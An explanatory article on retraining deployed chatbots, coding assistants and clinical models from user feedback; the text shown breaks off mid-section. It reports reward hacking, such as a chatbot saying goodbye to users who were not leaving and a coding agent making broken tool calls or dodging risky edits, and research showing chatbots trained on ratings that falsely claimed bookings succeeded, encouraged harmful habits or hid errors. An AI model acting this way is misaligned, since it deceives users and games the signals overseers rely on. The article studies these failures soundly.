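# How learning from user and clinician feedback can shift a deployed AI model in unintended directions

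## How a deployed AI system learns from feedback

Learning from deployment feedback means changing an AI model after its release based on how people respond to its outputs. For example, a chatbot user might tap a thumbs-up, a programmer might delete a suggested line of code, or a doctor might override an alert. The developer can use records of these responses to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. A record used this way is a feedback signal.

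Companies usually tune language models on the judgements of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that those judgements may not match the priorities of everyday users. In medicine, patients, treatments and disease rates change over time, so a risk model fitted to old records gradually gives wrong probabilities. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) discusses this decline as calibration drift. Most of the difficulties with retraining on fresh data, the apparent remedy in both settings, arise because the data come from people who have already seen the deployed model's output.

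### One chatbot reply

Han and colleagues built a training process around the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add to its messages, such as a cheerful goodbye. The software logs each reply, the conversation before it, and any heart, then labels the reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. Users add hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so nearly every 0 means only that the user didn't react, whether they were satisfied or annoyed.

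Logged hearts alone cannot guide a model's training, because during training the model writes new replies that no user has seen. Meta's team therefore trained a reward model, a second model that predicts the feedback a reply would get, in this case the probability that it would receive a heart. They used a million logged examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent to provide enough positive cases.

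After that, training needs no live users. The chatbot's model writes four replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training step moves the chatbot towards the highest-scoring reply. A penalty limits how far the chatbot can drift from its starting point. The team combined the heart score with scores from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They produced three versions of the chatbot, with heart-score weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

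The next step is testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the routine for ChatGPT at that time: offline tests on stored prompts, safety tests, hands-on use by staff, and finally an A/B test with a small number of users. An A/B test randomly gives each user one of two versions of a system (Meta compared three) and measures what they do. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than luck would produce must come from the version. In Meta's test, each version answered about a million prompts. At the rates the paper reports, the version without heart training would have collected some 1,000 hearts and the most heavily heart-trained version some 1,280, a rise of 28 percent. This is solid evidence that heart training increased hearts, but weaker evidence that it improved quality, because the test counted the same thing that the training had rewarded.

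If the company releases the new version, that version begins to collect feedback of its own and the cycle starts again.

Some developers train without a reward model. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. A suggestion with probability *p* of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

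Somebody still has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up for another coding assistant, in which the plug-in reports a rejection when the user makes some other edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. The model is therefore trained as if a programmer who was still thinking after ten seconds had rejected the suggestion.

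Cursor's method also depends on on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the model being trained, because the calculation behind each update averages over that version's suggestions. Once the weights change, the logged suggestions come from an older version, so Cursor has to deploy the new version to users to collect more. A reward model relaxes this requirement because it can score text from any version, but its scores are predictions, and they become less reliable as the replies become less like the ones users rated.

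### One hospital alert

Since October 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTwatch to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. A model of this type gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. The clinician who receives the alert may examine the patient, order tests, start treatment or do nothing. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of them, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next.

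The chart later records whether the patient deteriorated, and that outcome becomes the label for retraining, 1 for yes and 0 for no. No reward model is necessary, because training can compare the predicted probability directly with the outcome. But the chart doesn't show what would have happened without the alert. A patient who recovered because the alert led to early treatment is labeled 0, the same as a patient who was never in danger. Colacci and colleagues did the retraining only in simulation, to help decide whether to retrain CHARTwatch.

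Work on such models very often uses two measures. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model flags as positive. If 950 of 1,000 patients stay well and the model raises an alert for 95 of those 950, the rate is 10 percent. With a lower threshold, the model catches more of the patients who deteriorate but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (short for "area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

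Both measures need true labels, but a deployed model can affect the recorded labels. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulates yearly updates of a model that predicts death within 48 hours in intensive care, updating it on each year's patients and testing it on the next year's. The paper warns that such a model can get worse while its performance on the recorded labels looks steady or even improves. One safeguard is to test every update on data that the model in use has never influenced. The system in *AEGIS*, for example, tests each new version of a sepsis model on a fixed set of 4,067 patients and rejects any version that catches fewer than 65 percent of the true cases.

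### The signals

Feedback is explicit when someone deliberately rates or corrects an output, and implicit when the developer treats ordinary behaviour as a rating. Usage of the terms varies. Han and colleagues class the heart as implicit, although a user has to choose it. They also list signals that take no effort from the user, such as whether the conversation continues, the mood of the next message, and whether the person returns the next day. An outcome in a patient's chart fits neither description well because it records what happened to the patient, not anyone's opinion of the model.

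| Signal | Who or what supplies it | Usual reading | What else can leave the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, heart | User | The reply was good or bad | A heart as a way of saying goodbye |
| Follow-up message | User | An annoyed tone means the last reply failed | The user was already annoyed |
| Suggested edit kept or deleted | User | Kept code is good code | Nobody has checked the code yet |
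| Return the next day | User | The user is satisfied | Habit |
| Alert accepted or overridden | Clinician | The alert was right or wrong | The clinician had already started treatment |
| Draft edited before signing | Clinician | The draft had errors | A preference for other wording |
| Image relabelled | Radiologist or pathologist | The model's label was wrong | Specialists disagree about the case |
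| Outcome after a prediction | Patient's chart | The prediction was right or wrong | Treatment changed the outcome |

### How often the model changes

Online learning means repeatedly updating a model on data gathered while it is in use. These updates can be hours or years apart. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, can change as often as every five hours. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant, and tests each one offline, with its own staff and in A/B experiments. OpenAI made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Updates are slower in medicine. Jenkins and colleagues cite QRISK, a cardiovascular disease score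 that its developers update yearly, and EuroSCORE, a heart surgery risk score whose second version came some 13 years after the first.

Update cycles differ in length partly because some labels take longer to arrive. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, but when a model predicts death within 48 hours, no one can label a patient a survivor until two days have passed. Developers also choose how often to update. Short cycles keep the data on-policy and let engineers repair a fault the same day, but they leave only hours to notice a fault between updates.

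A system can also adapt without any change to its weights. Some chatbots store notes about a user and add them to the input in later conversations, so the same model answers two people differently. OpenAI reported that in some cases such memory worsened sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. A test of the model without a user's stored notes would miss such a change.

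### Target, proxy and three faults

The target is what the developer wants, such as correct advice, working code or a patient who recovers. The proxy is the measurable stand-in that the training rewards. Han and colleagues say that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But retention is also a proxy, and neither measures whether the advice was right. The team also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

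Proxy and target can come apart in three ways, and it matters which one is at work because the repairs differ.

The feedback signal may leave out part of what developers want the model to learn. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, so Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. This flaw is in the data before training begins. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a skin-lesion classifier reaches the highest accuracy by getting benign cases right and occasionally missing a cancer, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Developers can fix this kind of flaw by adding the missing information to the signal, as Meta tried to do with its separate safety score.

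Training may also produce behaviour that scores well on the feedback signal without serving the target, which engineers call reward hacking. Users had reacted to goodbyes with hearts in the past, and the version of Meta's chatbot trained most heavily on hearts began to say "bye" repeatedly to users who were not leaving. In a hypothetical case from Challen and colleagues, an automated pump for heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, gives a pulse of the drug just before each blood test, so the readings look good while the patient's clotting is out of control between tests. The readings may have tracked the patient's clotting quite well until the pump optimised them. Developers can change the reward or train on it less heavily.

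Finally, the model may change the data it later learns from, creating a feedback loop even when every label is accurate. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians treat the patients it flags, their blood pressure stays up, and the successful warnings look like false alarms. Conversely, if a model predicts that certain patients will die and doctors therefore withhold a scarce treatment from them, the deaths that follow can seem to confirm the prediction. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that the score in use becomes one of the causes of the outcome, so a new score that replaces it is miscalibrated. More careful labelling would not help, because the developer needs some estimate of what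 would have happened without the model.

### Four views of the practice

Companies with fast update cycles tend to favour training on what users do and fixing faults as they appear. Jackson and colleagues argue that people with real work to finish are hard to fool, and that each reward hack amounts to a bug report. Critics of training for approval answer that users can like a reply that is false or bad for them, and then nobody reports the problem. Another objection, mainly from research on clinical models, is that a deployed model degrades its own training data, which would happen even if every user and doctor judged perfectly. The most cautious position is to keep a model fixed between reviewed updates. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* favours periodic updates after a full evaluation over continuous ones, which may drift. But *Developing, Purchasing,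 Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, from a group of radiology societies, tells users to expect a fixed model's performance to decline over time.

Some of these positions are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about facts: what a rating records, which users leave ratings, whether a clinician's correction is a better guide than a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, when repeated updating improves a model or degrades it, and whether the checks before and after a release detect a shift before it does harm.

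## The case for training on what users do

Developers who train on user behaviour object that the alternatives rely on substitutes for real users. A company can pay annotators to compare replies or score the model on simulated tasks, but any difference between these substitutes and the model's eventual users introduces error into training.

For Han and colleagues, the poor substitute is the annotator, who follows guidelines that researchers wrote. Cursor's engineers make a similar argument about simulation. Composer is an agent, meaning that it reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a programmer's instructions. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues report that this works very well, because a simulated computer can closely match a real one. The programmer is much harder to simulate. A second model can play the part, but its mistakes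 about how people behave then enter the training. (The same objection applies to the simulated-user experiments that critics of approval training rely on.)

Real use also provides plentiful, current data. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain, and programmers produce the feedback simply by working. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the value of current data in another Meta product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions' conversations. In an A/B test, the fresh prompts raised engagement depth (how much people used the characters, among those who used them at all) by 10.6 percent and engagement breadth (how regularly people used them during the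 test) by 1.6 percent.

### Hearts on Meta AI

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Hearts had a closer link to retention than thumbs up. A 10-point rise in hearts went with 8 percent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 percent higher for thumbs up and 7 percent lower for thumbs down. The calculation adjusted for how many prompts the user sent and how often they generated images on the first day, but it couldn't adjust for enthusiasm. Someone who likes the product from the start may both give hearts and come back, so a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

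The reward model predicted hearts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.10) with reply length.

A less obvious worry was that a reward model trained on hearts could learn which conversations attract them instead of which replies deserve them. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, which makes it clear that the reply caused the preference, but hearts attach to single replies in unrelated conversations. The team tested this using a public set of paired replies from Anthropic. They discarded one reply from each pair, trained on the rest, and lost only about 3 percent in accuracy at ranking replies. This is reassuring, but every reply in that set had been judged, while most replies on Meta AI receive no feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*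 (2026) treats this missing feedback as a statistical problem. It assumes that a user's feedback depends on both whether they liked the reply and whether they bothered to act, and tries to estimate whether they liked it from records that mix the two.

The most useful result for a developer is that the reward model's scores can predict how users will respond to a new version. Han and colleagues ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the reward model's scores for each version, and compared the averages with changes in how often users gave heart reactions in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. A company could therefore screen out a version that users would like less before any user saw it.

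However, Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts. Training on a reward model's scores also selects for replies that the reward model overrates, so a forecast that is accurate for ordinary versions may be wrong for heart-trained ones. The three versions in the final A/B test provide a small check on whether the forecast holds.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
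|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate, live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | | about 1% to 19% | about 19% to 37% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

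The predicted scores rose by 18 and 33 percent, while the actual rates at which users gave hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 percent. The reward model ranked the versions correctly, and its overestimates are within the test's margin of error. So after this amount of optimisation, the model could still predict hearts, at least.

The 9.7 percent gain is less certain than the 28 percent gain. It is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034), and the calculation treats each prompt as independent. One person can send many prompts, and someone who likes giving hearts may give several, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals indicate.

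Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4 percent for the lighter heart training and 16 percent for the heavier, but these percentages mean little because scores of this kind have no natural zero. Differences between scores mean more. Meta trained the helpfulness model with a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) in which the chance that an annotator prefers one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the gap between the two replies' scores. Taken at face value, the formula implies that annotators would prefer the reply from the version without heart training about 52 percent of the time against the lighter version (a gap of 0.07) and 56 percent of the time against the heavier one (a gap of 0.25). This is a modest loss, and a defender of the method could say that some loss is to be expected if annotators and users want different things.

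That defence doesn't apply to safety. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.4 percent to nearly 13 percent in both heart-trained versions. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the rise might be partly noise, but it is still too favourable to say that heart training raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

The tone changed most. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with a follow-up question only about half as often as before. In one example, the chatbot answers a user's greeting with a farewell. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the chatbot says goodbye each time. Han and colleagues quote "Bye! Sending Love!" as typical of the closing lines. In the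 training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation.

Training added up the weighted scores, so a high heart score could make up for a less helpful reply. The team suggests, but did not try, a stricter rule that would count the heart score only when helpfulness was already high. Under that rule, saying goodbye to someone who had just said hello would earn nothing.

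Han and colleagues consider their reward model useful mainly for tone and style, and they recommend using it alongside separate checks on facts, safety and helpfulness.

### A smaller role for user signals

The later Meta project on AI characters makes the case look narrower. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of their model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Over the earlier versions and the first one after launch, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. The project recorded gains over a series of releases, whereas the heart study compared three versions in a single test.

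But the main reward in this project came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies. The team also built models to predict what users would do, such as giving a thumbs up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these models were "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL" (reinforcement learning on replies the model generates during training), and gave four reasons:

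- Users often skip the thumbs up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The team connects this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score a reply by recognising the type of conversation.
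- The model gives too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest reply.

The first two match what happened with hearts, where follow-up questions halved and goodbyes multiplied. Nie and colleagues kept two of the predictors, for thumbs up and for continuing, but only to help rank candidate replies when selecting examples for the next round of training. The team still uses users' behaviour to judge whether a new version is better, but paid annotators supply most of the training data.

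Results from outside Meta are similarly mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in ordinary chat logs because asking people directly can disrupt them. They tested whether a model improves when its training includes what the user complained about (a need for clarification, for instance) as well as the fact that the user complained. Including the content of the complaint helped on a set of short questions but not on a set of longer, more complex ones.

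### Edits, suggestions and clicks

Users who give a response a heart are mostly reacting to its tone. In programming, whether the user keeps the code is a more concrete signal, because code they keep has passed some kind of check, even if only a quick one.

Each cycle of Composer's live training starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version to users. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits stayed in the codebase, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delay fell by 10.3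 percent.

These are the company's own figures, reported without sample sizes or confidence intervals. The shorter delay could explain some of the drop in complaints, because a faster agent may annoy people less even if its code is no better. More edits will also persist if the agent avoids difficult changes, which Composer began to do at one stage, as described below. The results would be easier to interpret alongside the number of tasks that users completed.

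Live training is also only one part of how Cursor builds these models. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further training on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in close imitations of the real Cursor environment. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. This suggests that training on real use supplements simulation rather than replacing it.

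The results for Tab are easier to interpret. The new model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from showing programmers fewer unwanted suggestions, which was Cursor's goal. An older approach, which Jain attributes to GitHub Copilot, adds a separate filter that estimates the chance of acceptance from 11 features and hides a suggestion when the estimate is below 15 percent. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself to make no suggestion when acceptance was unlikely, so that the decision could draw on everything the model had learned about code.

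Acceptance rate has its own weakness, because very short suggestions can easily raise it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the original Copilot was designed to maximise acceptance rate, but the company later realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub added other measures, including how many characters users accept and then keep, and reports a 20 percent rise in that measure. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion, unlike the simple version with 0.75 and −0.25.

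Meta has also run a trial with clicks on advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests alternative wordings of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The tool's reward model was trained on about 7 million pairs of human-written texts. The two advertisements in each pair had the same image, title and target audience and differed only in their main text, and each had at least 2,000 views. This design removes the main doubt about hearts, because a difference in clicks within a pair can only come from the wording or from chance.

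Even so, the reward model picked the more successful text in only about 57 percent of new pairs, though that was enough to be useful. For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers received either the click-trained model or one trained to imitate a curated set of ads. About 3.3 percent of views led to a click with the click-trained model and 3.1 percent with the other, a relative gain of 6.7 percent (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a range for that gain from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5 percent more variations of their ads, which suggests that they liked its output.

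This is the best controlled of the cases, since advertisers were randomly assigned, and its signal matters commercially. But it is a mild test of the method. Jiang and colleagues trained the model once, on past advertisements written by people, so its own output never became training data. They compared training on clicks with imitation, which leaves open whether clicks are a better guide than annotators' preferences. They also acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. The trial did not measure whether people were glad they had clicked.

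### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Reward hacking appeared in several of these projects, and Jackson and colleagues expect more of it in live training, because a model can exploit every step between the user's behaviour and the final reward. But they argue that live training also exposes the hacks, because a model that hacks its reward leaves a real programmer with unfinished work, whereas in a simulation it just gets a higher score.

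The first example concerns tool calls, the structured requests by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the tool call was invalid. Suppose a successful attempt scores +1, a failed attempt scores −1, and a discarded example scores 0. If the chance of success is *p*, an honest attempt scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so a broken call scores better than an honest attempt whenever *p* is below one half. On a task with a 20 percent chance of success, for example, an honest attempt averages −0.6.

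Suppose Composer would complete 90 percent of the easier half of 100 tasks and 20 percent of the harder half. If it tries them all, it completes 55 and its average reward is 0.1 per task. If it breaks its calls on the harder half, it completes only 45, so programmers get less done, but its average reward rises to 0.4 and its success rate on the examples that Cursor keeps rises from 55 to 90 percent.

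Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which score −1. An honest attempt with probability *p* of success then scores 2*p* higher on average, so it is better whenever it has any chance of succeeding.

Tab's reward deliberately has the same structure. The model gets 0 for making no suggestion, and Cursor wants it to make none when acceptance is unlikely. Whether an option with a neutral reward is a sensible feature or a loophole depends on how it affects the user. A programmer who sees no suggestion can just keep typing, but one who has given an agent a task gets nothing from a broken call.

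The second hack was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not count against it. Training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Clarifying questions are often a good idea, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing. The rate of edits began to drop sharply, and Cursor changed the reward to stabilise it. Heart training, by contrast, led the chatbot to ask fewer questions. Neither reward measured whether the user needed a question.

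Jackson and colleagues conclude from such examples that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, then a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is true but doesn't support their conclusion, since a reward hack is a case where the reward fails to capture what users want. Their conclusion therefore depends on the factual claim that people doing real work will make the failure noticeable.

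User feedback has not reliably revealed when this training goes wrong. Cursor caught the clarifying questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues mention no complaints from users. At Meta, users gave 28 percent more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye, and the team found the problem by reading replies and counting words. Jiang and colleagues saw irrelevant and repetitive advertising text appear when training went on too long. To address this, they checked the model against a second reward model, trained on different data, and against a small set of human judgements.

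The clearest case of live use exposing a fault comes from the character project. When Nie and colleagues tested version 12, the reward model for user traffic preferred its replies to those of the previous version 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But among real users, the breadth of engagement barely moved and its depth fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. This supports Cursor's argument, because users' behaviour contradicted a score that looked excellent. However, live use exposed this fault because it made the characters less engaging, and the same test would have missed a fault that made them more engaging.

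So the claim holds for faults that users or monitors can see. A programmer notices when a broken tool call stops the work, and a falling edit rate shows up on a chart if someone is tracking it. But if Composer writes code that runs correctly but contains a security hole, and the programmer keeps the edit, it counts as a success in the training data. The same happens if a chatbot gives false advice in a kind tone and the user reacts with a heart. More users would only add more records of the same kind.

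Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon to reflect bugs that surface later. If Cursor releases a version every five hours, a bug that takes a month to surface will be discovered more than 140 versions later. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished work. That should help with faults that are visible when the work is delivered, but not with those that appear later.

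The cause of a fault may be unclear even when the fault is easy to see. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their model from using more and more emojis by removing emojis from everything the reward model read. Average use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, which changing the reward model's input did not prevent.

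## The case that user approval is the wrong target

A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by solving the user's problem, but also by hiding a failure, agreeing with a mistaken belief, or gradually changing what the user wants. Because training uses only the rating to score a response, it reinforces all of these in the same way.

Critics conclude that approval is the wrong target and that better training methods may make things worse. With a weak method, a model may learn only the easy ways to please people, such as a cheerful tone. With a stronger one, it learns more ways to raise ratings, including harmful ones, so approval can keep rising while users benefit less.

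### What the rater cannot see

When ChatGPT searches the web, users rate its answer without seeing the pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when feedback comes from people who, like these users, see only part of what happened.

In the proof, a rater compares two records of an AI agent's work, each showing only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest, estimates how good each outcome was, and tends to choose the record with the higher estimate. The developer trains on these choices as if the rater had seen everything. The proof also assumes that the number of comparisons is unlimited and that the same events always produce the same record.

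Under these assumptions, training maximises how good the work looks on average (*L*) instead of how good it is (*V*). Suppose no behaviour is both the best-looking and the truly best. The best-looking behaviour then has a higher *L* and a lower *V* than the truly best one, so its gap *L* − *V* is larger. This gap equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can be larger only if the rater overestimates the work more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, and they call the second overjustification when the agent gives up real quality to achieve it.

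Their main example is an agent that installs graphics software. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so that a failed installation leaves an empty log. An empty log could also mean that the agent never tried. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 6, a skipped one 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user takes longer to discover it. If half of all attempts succeed, showing errors is worth 0.5 on average and hiding them is worth 0. But a rater who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that an empty log conceals a failure will value that log at −0.6, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.7 on average. Training would favour hiding errors unless the rater put that chance above five in six.

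Making raters more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default. If the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the work, training pushes the agent to produce long logs that the user would rather not read.

A developer could instead model the rater's blind spots. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had chosen the wrong behaviour. This approach led to the right behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. But when two outcomes leave the same record, ratings cannot show how the rater would value each one separately.

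Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real raters don't calculate expected values, but they expect real mistakes to be at least as damaging as those in their model. The theorem shows which kind of error to expect when appearance and quality conflict, but not how often they conflict.

### What users come to want

That analysis assumes the rater's values are fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's ratings depend on their state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

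Their example is Bob, who may see conspiracy theories online. At first he would rate this content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing scores 0. Over ten steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories scores −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800. Judged by Bob's original preferences, the same ten steps are worth −1,000. The system's total exceeds the score for showing him nothing from the third step on, and each further step widens the gap between that total and the one based on his original preferences.

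Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases. In these cases, the person has two possible states of mind, and a particular action by the system moves them permanently from the original state to the other. If the system can achieve a higher long-run average rating after the change than without it, every optimal strategy over a long enough period brings about the change. Any loss in ratings from making the change occurs only once, while the system collects the higher ratings at every later step.

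Training a system on shorter-term outcomes removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but loses users' trust later, and a system trained only on the next click isn't penalized for using it.

Another idea is to decide in advance which of a person's changing preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find a flaw in each. Judging by initial preferences can entrench them. For instance, if someone starts therapy with unhealthy beliefs, a chatbot trained on their early ratings may reinforce those beliefs. Judging by final preferences rewards the system for influencing them. The most cautious rule permits only strategies that the person would consider at least as good as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, the only strategy it permits is inaction.

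The mathematics does not determine which influence is harmful. A tutor who gets a reluctant student to enjoy algebra could produce the same pattern of ratings as the system that converts Bob, yet most people would call what the tutor did good teaching. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and conclude that somebody has to make a moral judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Changing what people want can be good, so the argument against approval is only that a rating given after the change cannot show whether it was good for them.

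### Training on simulated thumbs

Both papers describe incentives, but a real training method might never find the behaviour those incentives favour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that had already had safety training.

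The researchers generated about 130,000 opening situations with another language model. In each training round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers then used KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, to train the chatbot to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the disapproved ones. The new version held the next round of conversations, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers evaluated the version with the highest ratings because a company would probably choose that one.

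They used four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and likes replies that support giving in | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, dislikes errors, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, steer the user away from booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
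| Advice | Asks whether to try something harmful, and tends to rate later replies higher after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Reveals a political opinion and likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Before this training, the chatbot rarely behaved harmfully, apart from some poor replies in the advice setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. KTO relies only on random variation between replies to find new behaviour, but this was enough to overcome the model's safety training.

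Williams and colleagues built much of the incentive for harmful behaviour into the experiment. In the therapy setting, for example, the instructions for rating replies about overspending said that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision. The booking tool failed every time, and the chatbot's instructions said that users could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would.

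The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model harmful behaviour if that behaviour gets higher ratings, even when the model starts out safe. But it provides almost no evidence about how often real users rate harmful behaviour higher.

### When only a few users are gameable

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a gambling problem probably don't want it to recommend more gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were gameable, meaning that they could give positive feedback to harmful replies. The rest preferred replies that discouraged the harmful behaviour.

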